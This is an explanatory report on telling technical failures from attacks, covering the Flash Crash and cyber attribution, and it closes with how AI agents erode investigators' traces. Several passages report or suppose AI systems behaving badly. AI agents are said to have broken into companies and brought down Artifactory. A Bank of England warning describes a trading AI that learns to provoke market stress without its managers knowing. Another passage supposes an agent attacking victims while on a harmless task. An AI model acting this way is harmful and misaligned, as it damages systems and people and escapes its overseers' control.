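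The report leaked, and by 18 November a security blog post, *Water Supply System Apparently Hacked, with Physical Damage* (2011), was treating the case as settled: "That debate is now over: we have an existence proof." The post attributed the story to press reports and was right about the broader point that such attacks were possible, but the evidence for this one was a login five months before the pump failed.

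ICS-CERT, the federal team that dealt with incidents in industrial control systems, heard about the report on 16 November. It interviewed staff, inspected the plant and collected logs. A week later, ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) stated that neither it nor the FBI had found evidence of an intrusion, although the analysis of why the pump had failed was unfinished. Mimlitz told Zetter that the logs pointed to an electrical or mechanical failure and did not show anyone turning the control system on and off. He attributed the "glitches" that the intelligence report had treated as signs of an intruder to the old remote access system, which another contractor had modified badly about a year before.

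### The Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the electricity systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. Spain lost 15 gigawatts, about 60% of its supply, in five seconds, according to La Nación's *España afirma que apagón se debió a factores técnicos, no a ciberataque*. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, soon said it had detected no cyberattack. The government declined to rule out any cause, and the day after the blackout a judge at Spain's national court opened an inquiry into possible computer sabotage.

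Spain ran both kinds of search at once after its April 2025 blackout. Slides from the Spanish government's *Análisis de las circunstancias que concurrieron en el cero eléctrico* (2025) describe a committee, ordered by the National Security Council on 30 April, with one working group on the electricity system, which met 16 times, and another on cybersecurity, which met 11 times. PV Tech's *Spanish Minister rules out cyberattack as reason for April’s blackout* (2025) reports that the energy minister, Sara Aagesen, told parliament on 14 May that there was no evidence of a cyberattack on the grid operator. That finding came 16 days after the blackout and covered only one company, although many others own the power stations and solar farms on the grid. The committee's full report, on 17 June, attributed the blackout to technical causes and ruled out any cyberattack.

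The European investigation took much longer. In October, Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the board chair of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, had seen no sign of a cyberattack, but that data was missing and investigators could not yet explain some of the lost generation. The final report came out on 20 March 2026, nearly eleven months after the blackout. ENTSO-E (2026), summarising the work of a 49-member panel, lists oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid reductions in output and generators disconnecting among many interacting factors.

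Sabotage had seemed plausible because plants far apart failed within seconds of one another, which can look like coordination. Generators protect themselves by disconnecting when the voltage gets too high. Slides that ENTSO-E (2026) prepared for the press show that solar and wind plants in five Spanish provinces, 928 megawatts in all, had disconnected by 12:33:17. Other generators followed as the voltage rose. Within another four seconds, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too. Automatic defences cut off some customers, but that could not stop a collapse driven by excessive voltage. The grid connected the plants that failed, much as a common supplier connected the organisations that CrowdStrike's update hit.

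The dispute over blame continued after the question of an attack was settled. In June 2025 Aagesen cited poor planning by grid operators. When the final report appeared, Red Eléctrica (2026) said it had not failed and pointed to generators whose voltage control fell short of the rules. Both had reasons to prefer their own explanations, but neither was still blaming a hacker.

| Incident | First suspicion | Cause | Time to a reliable answer | Deciding evidence |
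|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 2025 | Very large DDoS attack | Oversized file after a change to database permissions | About 2 hours to identify the file, 3 to confirm it | Service recovered with an old file |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Microsoft, with an attack also in question | Detection rule that read a missing value | At most 78 minutes inside the company, about 6 hours in public, 18 days for the full analysis | Failures matched one product's versions; crash dumps identified its driver |
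| Illinois pump, 2011 | Hackers in Russia | Electrical or mechanical failure | 15 days to rule out an intrusion | The contractor's explanation of his login; the control system's logs |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Cyberattack or sabotage | Cascading disconnections as voltage rose | 16 days for the grid operator, 50 for the government's report, 326 for the expert panel | Reconstruction of voltages and disconnections; a separate search for intruders |

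The short times come from companies that could inspect and reverse their own changes, and the long ones from investigators who had to collect records from other people. Investigators can also rule out an attack well before they find the cause. ICS-CERT dismissed the Russian hacker explanation while it was still working out what had broken the pump, and Aagesen cleared the grid operator's systems while the blackout was still unexplained. An official who mainly needs to know whether to stop an attacker can use that earlier, narrower answer if someone has searched the relevant systems.

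### Why people suspect an attack so early

Coincidence is part of the reason. Cloudflare's status page failed at the wrong moment, and Mimlitz happened to be in Russia when his client rang. Neither event was very remarkable by itself. People trying to explain a failure notice the odd facts around it and leave out the many ordinary ones.

Missing data also makes it harder to rule out an attacker. A machine stuck restarting cannot send diagnostic data, and investigators still lacked data five months after the Iberian blackout. During Cloudflare's outage, some of its own diagnostic tools used so much processing power that they slowed responses.

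People also suspect whatever threat has recently been in the news. At Cloudflare that threat was Aisuru, and in 2011 it was Stuxnet, sabotage software that had made deliberate damage look like breakage. Concern about attacks on industrial control systems had soared in the year after Stuxnet was discovered, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Illinois utility targeted by cybersaboteurs*.

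A less obvious reason is that security work causes outages. CrowdStrike's update was meant to catch a new attack technique. Cloudflare's permissions change was part of an effort to make its database more secure and reliable. Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare had another outage, of about 25 minutes, after changing its configuration to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in widely used web software. Such outages tend to happen when people are expecting attacks, because that is when engineers rush out changes to defend against them.

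People suspected AI of causing the November 2026 outages, which came after months of news about AI agents breaking into companies. Clayton may well be right that the outages had separate technical causes, but Clayton's account gave outsiders nothing like CrowdStrike's crash dumps to check.

The four cases in the table don't show that early suspicions of an attack are usually wrong. All four turned out to be faults, but they are well known largely because the suspicion was mistaken or the outage was enormous. Measuring how often such suspicions are right would require a list of every incident in which engineers suspected an attack, including the minor ones they resolved quickly. It would also require a list of attacks that people mistook for faults. Those are harder to count, since a company that blames a bad update and restores service may never look again. Some outages do have a more troubling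 cause. In July 2026, AI agents brought down Artifactory, a system for storing software packages.

In July 2026 a wave of disruptive cyberattacks hit dozens of water utilities in Minnesota, according to WIRED's *A Leaked Memo Ties Cyberattacks on Minnesota Water Utilities to Iran* (2026). As in Illinois, the warning came from a state intelligence centre and reached the press through a leak. The memo's attribution to Iran would need separate evidence, but an official who dismissed the warning because of the Illinois pump case would have ignored real attacks.

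## Explaining a market crash caused by interacting algorithms

Rolling back a change works when one component is broken, as at Cloudflare. But a market can crash even when every trading program follows its owner's instructions, so there may be no faulty file to replace. The best-studied example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by more than 5% in minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Regulators took nearly five months to publish an explanation, and prosecutors named a new suspect almost five years after the crash.

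### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt and an uncertain British election. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, had fallen about 1.5% by 2 p.m. in New York, according to Mary Schapiro's *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (2010). Schapiro chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market.

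The sharpest fall began in a futures contract called the E-mini. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. The E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, so investors can use it to bet on the market, or protect themselves against a fall, without trading 500 shares separately. Financial Planning's *Algorithm Set Off Flash Crash* reports that at 2:32 p.m. the asset manager Waddell & Reed scheduled the sale of 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The sale was a hedge, so it would make money if the shares the firm owned lost value.

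A computer program carried out the sale. It aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). This was the final report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures.

Under that rule, the more everybody else traded, the faster the program would sell. *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), by CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, reports that traders exchanged 73,880 contracts in the five minutes from 2:30 and 276,094 in the five minutes from 2:45. A program that sold exactly 9% of the volume throughout would have sold about 6,600 contracts in the first period and 24,800 in the second.

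Many of the early buyers were high-frequency trading firms, which use very fast computers to buy from people in a hurry to sell and then resell within seconds or minutes. They try not to hold much for long, and by about 2:41 they had bought more than they wanted and were selling too. Liquidity, the ability to sell quickly without moving the price much, was also disappearing. Orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million, according to a trade-press summary of the final report, FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

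The fast firms were then trading mostly with each other. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. It made the market look busy even though hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts, and the price fell another 1.7% in about fifteen seconds.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's stop logic software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Many investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level, and one such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. Stop logic pauses trading when a series of these orders would push the price outside a set range, which was six index points for the E-mini. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The price started to rise when trading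 resumed.

Some individual shares kept falling after the futures began to recover. Procter & Gamble reached its low of $39.37 almost two minutes later, and shares in the consultancy Accenture, which had opened above $40, sold for one cent at 2:47:54. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in both companies to look for buyers, and orders went to other exchanges. Many were market orders, which accept the best available price however bad it is. Once the serious buyers had gone, that price could be a stub quote, a placeholder that a dealer posts without expecting anyone to accept it, such as an offer to buy at one cent.

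The Dow reached its low at 2:47, down 9.16% from the previous day's close, and then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half. That evening the exchanges cancelled trades in 286 securities that had executed at prices at least 60% away from pre-crash levels.

### From a typing error to a sell program

One early theory was that a trader had made a "fat finger" error, typing billions instead of millions. Rumours blamed the bank Citigroup, and the same day CME Group issued an unusual statement that Citigroup's futures trading did not appear irregular. Five days later Schapiro told Congress that nobody had found a typing error, though she could not definitely rule one out. Her staff had also found no unusual earlier trading in Procter & Gamble, another suspected cause, and nothing consistent with hacking or terrorism.

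A single mistyped order in the futures market was unlikely to have caused the crash, because the exchange rejected any ordinary E-mini order above 2,000 contracts. The limit did not rule out human error altogether, since a mistake in a program's settings could still have produced a long stream of smaller orders.

Regulators had their main suspect, a big seller, within five days of the crash. The CFTC's chairman told Congress about the account on 11 May. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), published on 18 May, reported that the account had only sold, from about 2:32 to 2:51, and made up 9% of trading on average. But the report listed several working hypotheses instead of a cause, and pointed out that the same trader and others had made hedges of similar size before. It took the regulators 147 days from the crash to publish their judgment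 of what the account's selling had done.

The earlier hedges explain part of the delay, because a large sale was evidently not enough to crash the market. In the final report, CFTC and SEC staff compared the sale with one of similar size that the same firm had made within the previous year. In that earlier sale, the firm took more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, combining manual trading with programs that took account of price and time. The sale on 6 May took about twenty minutes. The comparison is useful because the seller was the same and the size was similar, but the market was also more nervous on 6 May, and nobody could test whether a slower program would have prevented the crash.

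### What the exchange and the researchers disputed

The final report described a chain of events: nervous investors, a large and fast sale, high-speed trading firms that bought and then resold, and a shortage of other buyers. In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton took this to mean that "there was no one culprit".

The next day, CME Group objected to the focus on the seller. It said that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and that the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales during the three and a half minutes before the low. It also said that the seller sold more than half of its contracts after the market had begun to rise. This is consistent with the regulators' estimate that the program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause.

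The exchange was defending its own market, but these are good objections to the idea that the size of the sale explains the crash. If selling nearly 40,000 contracts after the low didn't prevent a recovery, selling 35,000 before it should not have been enough by itself to cause a collapse. The 5% figure also counts against the simplest version of the feedback explanation, in which the program sold ever faster as the fast firms traded with each other, because it means the program was apparently falling behind its 9% target when prices were dropping fastest.

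The regulators' explanation could still be right despite both points. The seller's earlier trades could have left the fast firms unwilling to hold contracts, so that they were selling by the time the price fell fastest. The seller would then have mattered most before the steepest part of the crash, when its share of trading was less striking.

CME Group instead blamed the stock exchanges' inconsistent rules, which explain the Accenture trades better than the sale of futures does. According to the CFTC and SEC preliminary report, about 86% of securities never fell 10% below their 2:40 price, and the extreme losses were concentrated in the rest. The regulators could therefore be largely right about the broad fall, and CME about the one-cent trades. But the stock exchanges' rules don't explain why the futures fell first. The order of events doesn't settle the cause either, as Schapiro warned,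 because something in the stock market could have prompted somebody to sell futures.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010) used the futures exchange's audit trail, a record of every E-mini transaction, to sort more than 15,000 trading accounts into six groups by how they traded. High-frequency firms bought at first, then competed with long-term sellers for buyers. In a 2011 version, the researchers concluded that these firms did not trigger the crash but made it worse. In the version published in 2017, which compares 6 May with the three previous days, the researchers found that the most active of these firms did not change their trading pattern as prices fell.

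Those findings are consistent, because a firm that always resells quickly does little harm when other people want to buy but adds to the selling pressure when they don't. An investigator looking for a sudden change in a program's behavior would have found nothing wrong with such a firm's program. The study explains less about why the other buyers left, and it covers only the futures market. Kirilenko also worked at the CFTC when he presented the findings, which makes the study a weaker check on the regulators.

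### A manipulator in the same market

In April 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' home in west London, with fraud and market manipulation. They accused him of spoofing, or placing orders he intended to cancel before anyone could accept them, to give other traders a false picture of supply and demand. On 6 May 2010 his program allegedly kept up to $200 million of sell orders near the market price for more than two hours, moving them as the price moved. At times these orders allegedly made up 20 to 29% of all visible E-mini sell orders.

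Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, but the plea did not establish that he had caused the crash. His program had stopped by about 2:40 p.m., some five minutes before the low in futures, while Waddell & Reed's program was still selling. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, reconstructed the orders from that afternoon and judged it highly unlikely that his spoofing could have caused the crash. They found the regulators' original explanation more consistent with the data. He may still have contributed by scaring off buyers earlier in the afternoon, which is much harder to measure.

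When the case became public, CME Group repeated its conclusion that the futures market had not caused the crash, and said it would look at any new information. The first investigation may have missed Sarao because the CFTC was concentrating in May 2010 on the ten largest buyers and the ten largest sellers. A spoofer cancels most of his large orders, so they leave no large position behind. The regulators were also looking for hackers and terrorists, and they were probably right that none were involved, but a person was deliberately deceiving the market through an ordinary trading account a few minutes before it collapsed.

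### When several programs each made the difference

A common test of causation is to ask whether the harm would have happened without the suspected cause. The test works well for Cloudflare's oversized file, but it can identify several causes, or none, when programs react to one another.

Suppose that, in a simplified market, one sale lowers the price by 0.5%. Three firms run programs that respond to any fall by selling, and each program lowers the price by a further 30% of that fall. Together they add a fall of 0.45%, then another of 0.405% in response to that, and so on. The total fall is 0.5% divided by (1 − 0.9), or 5%. Without any one of the three programs, it would be 0.5% divided by (1 − 0.6), or 1.25%.

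Each of the three firms can therefore be blamed for 3.75 percentage points of a 5-point fall, and the original seller for all 5. Those amounts add up to 16.25 points because removing any one program would have prevented most of the fall, so the contributions are not shares of a total.

The opposite can happen if programs can replace one another. Suppose a fourth firm would have started selling in the same way if one of the three had stayed out. Removing any one of the three would then not have prevented the crash, so by the same test none of them caused it, although they did all the selling.

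The dispute over the crash of 6 May 2010 has a similar form, although nobody has numbers this clear for it. A slower sale, more patient high-frequency firms or more buyers might have prevented the crash. Consistent rules across stock exchanges might have prevented the one-cent trades. Someone who asks which program caused the crash is likely to blame the most unusual one, or one that belonged to somebody else.

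The Flash Crash also fits poorly into the four explanations of an incident. It comes closest to an ordinary fault, because nobody has shown that an attacker caused it and the programs followed fixed trading rules instead of choosing their own steps as AI agents do. But the crash could have happened without any program malfunctioning. Nobody had to identify the responsible program to stop the fall, because the five-second pause interrupted all of them.

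### The Treasury market, 15 October 2014

Something similar happened to US Treasury bonds, which are loans to the American government, on 15 October 2014, but investigators found no equivalent of Waddell & Reed. Disappointing retail sales figures came out at 8:30 a.m., and prices moved as expected. Then, between 9:33 and 9:45, the yield on ten-year bonds (the annual return a buyer gets at the current price) fell by 0.16 percentage points and went back up, with no news to explain it. A falling yield means a rising price, so the drop reflected a sudden rush to buy.

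Five agencies, including the Treasury, the SEC and the CFTC, published the *Joint Staff Report: The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* about nine months later, in July 2015. They found no single cause. Firms trading for themselves with fast programs accounted for more than half of the trading. These firms kept trading during those twelve minutes but offered smaller amounts at each price, while banks widened the gap between their buying and selling prices. The agencies also found more trades in which the same firm was both buyer and seller, presumably because separate programs inside one company had traded with each other. Knowing the firm behind such a trade would not identify the program responsible.

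Investigators with access to trading records worked for nine months without finding a culprit, perhaps because the records were incomplete or because there was no culprit. Better records would help only in the first case.

### The record investigators wanted

Kirilenko and colleagues could sort thousands of accounts because the E-mini traded on a single exchange that kept one audit trail. Shares traded on many exchanges and private venues, which kept different records. According to Schapiro, more than 17 million share trades took place between 2 and 3 p.m. on 6 May, and regulators using the existing tools often needed weeks or longer to identify large traders. She told Congress that a proposed Consolidated Audit Trail, a combined record of orders and trades, would let regulators receive most of the data needed to reconstruct trading in real time and the rest within days.

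The consolidated audit trail took fourteen years to build. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) dates the rule to 2012, the approved plan to 2016, and the exchanges' declaration that the system was fully in place to July 2024. The system replaced a process of joining separate records that the SEC calls cumbersome and "prone to error". Investigators can now follow an order from one trading venue to another, even if it is later cancelled. Under the 2016 plan, however, firms had until the next morning to report, and regulators waited several more days for corrected records. That is fast enough to shorten an investigation like the one in 2010, but much too slow to help during a twenty-minute crash.

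The audit trail covers American shares and options, according to XBRL International's *SEC opens broad review of the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026), so it also leaves out E-mini futures and Treasury bonds, the markets where these two episodes began. It does not identify people as its designers intended, because the SEC, for privacy reasons, has let the exchanges remove names, addresses and other personal details. Regulators have to get those details from older systems.

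The future of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is uncertain. Its 2025 budget was over $248 million, more than four times the SEC's 2016 estimate of annual costs. In March 2026 the SEC approved cuts to data retention, processing and reporting (XBRL International, *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail*, 2026), and in April it opened a review of the whole system. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, wants the SEC to pay for the system out of its own budget (*It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*). By August the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, was planning to restructure the system and rescind the 2012 rule that created it, according to Roland's *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says* (2026).

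Even a complete list of orders would not explain why a program placed them. In 2010 investigators could ask Waddell & Reed what instructions its program had. Instructions may explain less about the orders of an AI system that works out its own way to make money. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (2025), in *Financial Stability in Focus*, warned that such a system might learn that it profits from market stress and act to make stress more likely, without its human managers intending or knowing this. If this happened, the orders might look much like those of a high-frequency firm reselling contracts in a falling market. To tell the difference, investigators would need records from the firm running the system, and perhaps from the company that supplied the model.

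## Identifying a human attacker, and how long it takes

By half past four in the hospital case, undoing the update has repaired the storage service, but the maintenance account is still opening databases. The engineers phone the account's owner, who was asleep. An intruder now looks likely, and the official from the cyber agency wants to know who it is.

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide that question into three levels. At the tactical level, investigators ask how the intruder got in, what commands they ran and what they took. At the operational level, they ask what preparation the intrusion needed and whether it belongs to a larger campaign. At the strategic level, they ask who is responsible, what the motive was and how to respond. Uncertainty tends to grow from one level to the next because the answers depend less on forensic evidence and more on judgment.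 For example, investigators may be able to tell from code left on a server how an intruder opened a database, but rarely what the intruder wanted.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published a short manual for American intelligence agencies, *A Guide to Cyber Attribution*, in 2018. ODNI's *Cyber Threat Framework* page calls it a set of best practices with "a simple rubric" for describing attribution when information is incomplete or contradictory. The guide sorts evidence into tradecraft (an intruder's habits), infrastructure, malware, intent and reports from outside sources. It gives tradecraft the most weight, on the theory that habits are harder to change than tools.

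### Following the traces

Intruders need computers to send commands from and somewhere to put what they steal. Many groups reuse the same servers and web addresses to save money, so an address in the hospital logs may match one from an old case. If the intruder rented the server, investigators can seek registration records from the hosting company, but a hijacked server leads them to another victim, like Karen in Lin's example.

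Reused code can also help identify an intruder. Researchers were reasonably certain that Stuxnet's developers had written a later spying program called Duqu, because the two shared key modules that were not widely available. A common hacking tool would not have supported that link. Even rare code can mislead, since the security company FireEye has described suppliers who provide the same software to several groups, in which case the code may identify the supplier but not the intruder.

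Working hours and language give weaker clues. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers whose malware checked for instructions during Shanghai office hours and stopped at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. The Russian company Kaspersky suspected that native Spanish speakers had written a spying program called Careto, partly because its file names and passwords contained Spanish slang. Rid and Buchanan warn that both kinds of clue are easy to fake. Even genuine clues are imprecise. For example, a programmer who keeps Moscow office hours could equally be in Istanbul or Baghdad.

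The attacker's choice of victim and data narrows the list of suspects. Stolen card numbers suggest criminals, and stolen product designs suggest a competitor or a government helping one. One spying operation searched its victims' files for "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", material that few criminals would buy. Stolen patient records are less helpful, because both extortionists and spies want them. The preparation an attack needed can narrow the list further. Whoever built Stuxnet needed detailed knowledge of an Iranian nuclear plant and probably some of the same centrifuges for testing, which ruled out almost everyone except a few governments.

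Some of the best evidence comes from attackers' mistakes. A leader of the hacking collective Anonymous forgot to turn on the software that hid his IP address before joining a chat system that the FBI was watching. A CrowdStrike researcher used registration data to connect the online nickname "cpyy" to a man called Chen Ping, then found his photo album. Details in pictures from a folder called "office" led to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese military unit. Rid and Buchanan found this convincing, although they report that FireEye and Kaspersky were more sceptical of research into online identities.

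To attribute a well-hidden operation, investigators may need evidence from outside the computers. After the Moonlight Maze intrusions into American government networks came to light in 1998, military analysts combined the forensic data with intercepted communications and human sources. They also checked old overhead images of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment. Together, this evidence allowed them to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty, which few private companies could have done.

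None of these traces is enough alone to identify an attacker. *Six Signals for Threat Attribution* gives the example of North Korea's Lazarus Group, which for years approached employees of cryptocurrency companies with fake job offers. This pattern helped analysts recognise new campaigns, but an attribution is stronger when the tools, online identities and infrastructure also point to the same group.

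### What investigators can know by morning

In the hospital case, engineers can extract addresses, commands and suspicious files from the logs within hours and compare them with lists of known malicious ones. If something matches, they may be able to name a plausible group by morning. Taking an unfamiliar program apart usually takes days or weeks. Getting records from hosting companies may take longer, especially if the companies are abroad. Finding out who ordered the operation can take months, and investigators may never succeed.

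The 2018 guide similarly says that attribution often takes weeks or months, but that intelligence agencies can sometimes manage it within hours, with accuracy and confidence that depend on their data. Rid and Buchanan write that less time means lower-quality attribution, and that in a serious crisis politics may move faster than the investigation.

Investigators can give an unidentified group a temporary name so that defenders can use what is already known about it. Mandiant, a security company then part of FireEye, labelled the intruders in the 2020 SolarWinds case UNC2452 shortly after the discovery. It merged that label with APT29, a group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence, only "many months later". In the meantime, defenders could block UNC2452's addresses and look for its malware without knowing about the link to APT29.

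### When investigators knew and when governments spoke

For six prominent cases, the table lists the earliest known judgment separately from the formal government statement. In the Sony case, intruders wiped computers and published internal files. WannaCry was ransomware that spread by itself, and NotPetya was a destructive program that spread through networks from Ukraine. The SolarWinds intruders hid spying code in updates to widely used network software. In the Bybit case, thieves took about $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange.

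| Incident | Day zero | Earliest known judgment | Formal government attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014, discovery | 23 days: officials told reporters it was North Korea | 25 days: FBI |
| Democratic National Committee (DNC) | 14 June 2016, first public report | Same day: the report blamed Russian agents | 115 days: United States |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017, outbreak | 3 days: researchers noticed code shared with Lazarus; about a month: US National Security Agency, with moderate confidence | 220 days: United States |
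| NotPetya | 27 June 2017, outbreak | About 5 months: CIA, with high confidence | 4 days: Ukraine; 233 days: Britain and the United States |
| SolarWinds | 13 December 2020, public disclosure | Same day: people familiar with the case told reporters it was Russia | 23 days: US agencies said "likely Russian"; 123 days: United States named Russia's foreign intelligence service |
| Bybit | 21 February 2025, theft | Same day: an independent investigator linked the thieves' wallets to Lazarus | 5 days: FBI |

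Several dates in the third column come from press reports citing officials, so investigators may have known earlier. The day-zero column also leaves out some delay. The SolarWinds campaign had been running for nine months before FireEye reported it, according to American University's *The Evolution of Cyber Attribution*.

The long gaps include time governments spent deciding whether to name the attacker, so they overstate how long identification took. By mid-June 2017 the National Security Agency reportedly thought North Korea was behind WannaCry, but the White House did not say so until December. In *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, Egloff and Smeets explain that the decision involves trade-offs over allies' positions and the wider political situation, as well as knowledge of the attacker. Governments also hesitate to reveal how they identified the attacker. *The Law of Attribution*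 (2018) dates the first public report of the DNC intrusion to June 2016. The US government formally blamed Russia that October, but *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* points out that its statement gave no supporting evidence.

The FBI had unusual advantages in the Sony and Bybit cases. According to later press reports, the National Security Agency had had access to North Korean networks for years before the Sony attack. The Bybit thieves had to move the stolen funds across a public ledger, where investigators could compare their wallets with those used in earlier thefts. Someone who breaks into a hospital database to read it leaves no comparable trail.

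The cases in the table are not a representative sample, since governments have more reason to investigate notorious attacks. *The Attribution Dividend*, from the German foreign policy institute SWP, notes that public attribution efforts have focused on operations that destroy data or disrupt services. Broader figures come from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project that collects public reports. Its *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* covers 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024.

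EuRepoC finds that someone eventually attributes the vast majority of recorded incidents. Attackers' own claims and unofficial political statements come sooner than official statements and legal charges, and the average delay has been falling. Some of that fall may appear only because slow attributions of recent incidents haven't happened yet. If half of each year's attributions take six months and the other half take three years, the true average is 21 months, but a researcher who looks one year after the incidents will find only the fast half and report six months. EuRepoC acknowledges a version of this problem, saying that old, still unattributed operations can affect the averages.

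EuRepoC also counts from the start of an incident, when the victim may not know about it. EuRepoC's *EU Media Reporting Tracker* found that news outlets in nine EU countries reported incidents an average of eight months after they began, and in one case after 108 months. Much of the measured delay may therefore pass before anyone starts investigating. An official who has already found an intruder in the logs will probably form early suspicions sooner than the averages suggest, but will probably have to wait longer for proof.

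### Solar Sunrise, 1998

In early February 1998, intruders began breaking into unclassified American military computers that ran the Solaris operating system and handled work such as logistics. The United States was sending forces to the Gulf at the time because Iraq was obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors. Some of the connections came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials feared that Iraq was trying to disrupt the deployment. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, called the intrusions the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen.

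The intruders were two teenagers in California, mentored by Ehud Tenenbaum, an 18-year-old Israeli. Investigators found them by obtaining court orders and tracing the connections back, one machine at a time, to an internet provider in northern California. FBI agents searched the teenagers' homes on 25 February, about three weeks after the military first noticed the intrusions. Israeli police arrested Tenenbaum in March.

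Nobody had planted the clues that pointed to Iraq. The provider in the Emirates was one of the places through which the intruders had routed their connections. The timing was a coincidence, or perhaps just a reason for officials to pay attention. Asking the operational question of how much preparation the attack needed might have made them more cautious, because the intruders used a known flaw that already had a patch, and anyone who had read about it could have tried it.

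Preconceptions help to explain why the theory was so attractive. Rid and Buchanan give the hypothetical example of Saudi investigators who trace an attack to local Shia activists and assume, without enough evidence, that Iran ordered it. American officials in 1998 were already thinking about Iraq, much as Cloudflare's engineers were already thinking about Aisuru.

### Olympic Destroyer, 2018

A false flag is evidence planted to make investigators blame someone else. On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, malware that researchers called Olympic Destroyer knocked out Wi-Fi, the Games' website and other systems. Over the next few weeks, security companies found similarities between the malware and code from Chinese groups, from North Korea's Lazarus Group and from the Russian operation behind NotPetya.

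The most persuasive clue was the Rich header, a small block of data that Microsoft's programming tools automatically add to a program. It records which versions of the tools built the program. Kaspersky found that the header in one Olympic Destroyer file exactly matched the one in an older Lazarus program. The match seemed too specific to be an accident.

Kaspersky's researchers became suspicious because the intruders' methods at an infected site in South Korea did not fit Lazarus. They re-examined the file and found that its header described tools from the late 1990s, but the rest of the program contained material that only a much later version of those tools could have produced. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program. Kaspersky published this finding on 8 March, 27 days after the attack.

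Discovering the forgery did not identify the attacker. Michael Matonis, a researcher at FireEye, found better evidence when he set aside the destructive program and studied infected documents that the attackers had sent months earlier. He traced the servers behind those documents to a web address that hackers had used against American election offices in 2016, a link that pointed to Russian military intelligence. By 24 February 2018, American officials had reportedly also concluded that Russian military intelligence was responsible and that the Russians had tried to frame North Korea. Britain and the United States formally attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence in October 2020, two years and eight months after the ceremony.

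Traces that an attacker would have had to plan long in advance to fake, such as the servers these attackers had used the year before, are safer evidence than a header, which they could change in minutes. Matching code is especially suspect once other people can study it. Jon DiMaggio, who writes about cyber warfare, told TechTarget's *Case study* that criminal gangs read analysts' reports on state hackers and copy the techniques.

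The Cipher Brief argues that false flags may be meant less to fool intelligence services, which have other sources, than to make the public doubt the attribution. That seems right for a dispute between governments that lasts years, but if officials must decide the same night, a false flag can succeed even if investigators see through it two weeks later. In the hospital case, a thief who knew about the customer's AI agent could leave text in the logs suggesting that the agent had taken the key, and hope that officials would spend the morning switching off AI systems.

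### When an agent does the work

AI agents weaken several of the traces that investigators usually rely on. An agent can write a new program for each victim, so investigators may have no older program to compare it with. The names in the code may reflect the model's conventions instead of the operator's native language. The agent can also work through lunch, nights and weekends. An operator can ask the agent to add false clues, such as Spanish slang, with much less effort than adding them by hand.

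Skill also becomes less useful for narrowing the list of suspects. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) distinguishes governments with advanced capabilities from thrill seekers who know little but can get publicly available hacking tools. A thrill seeker's attack may look more like a government's if the tool is a capable AI agent. This matters less for attacks that need rare equipment or inside knowledge, such as Stuxnet, which would still have required centrifuges for testing.

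The effect on tradecraft may be the most serious, because the 2018 guide relied on it so heavily. If an agent chooses the steps, many of the habits investigators observe will be the model's. Investigators could then mistake two unrelated gangs using the same model for one group, or one gang that changed models for two. A person's habits in setting up the agent might still be distinctive, but the victim usually can't see them. Investigators need other behavioural signs, such as the pace of commands, to recognise that the operator is an agent.

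Other traces survive because an agent still needs resources. Somebody has to rent or hijack a server, and get access to a model or run one. A thief has to move stolen money before spending it. People also still make mistakes, as the operator of Operation Snowball did by leaving a working folder open to the internet. A language expert can learn very little from messages such as "Go on" and "Stop", but the timestamps could suggest when a person was awake.

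The list of victims is a less reliable guide to purpose when an AI agent may have carried out the attack. Investigators may still be able to infer what a person wanted if that person chose the victims. But if an agent found them while pursuing a harmless task, investigators looking for a political or financial motive may see one that isn't there. An odd mixture of targets could come from an agent without instructions, or from a careless criminal scanning a range of addresses.

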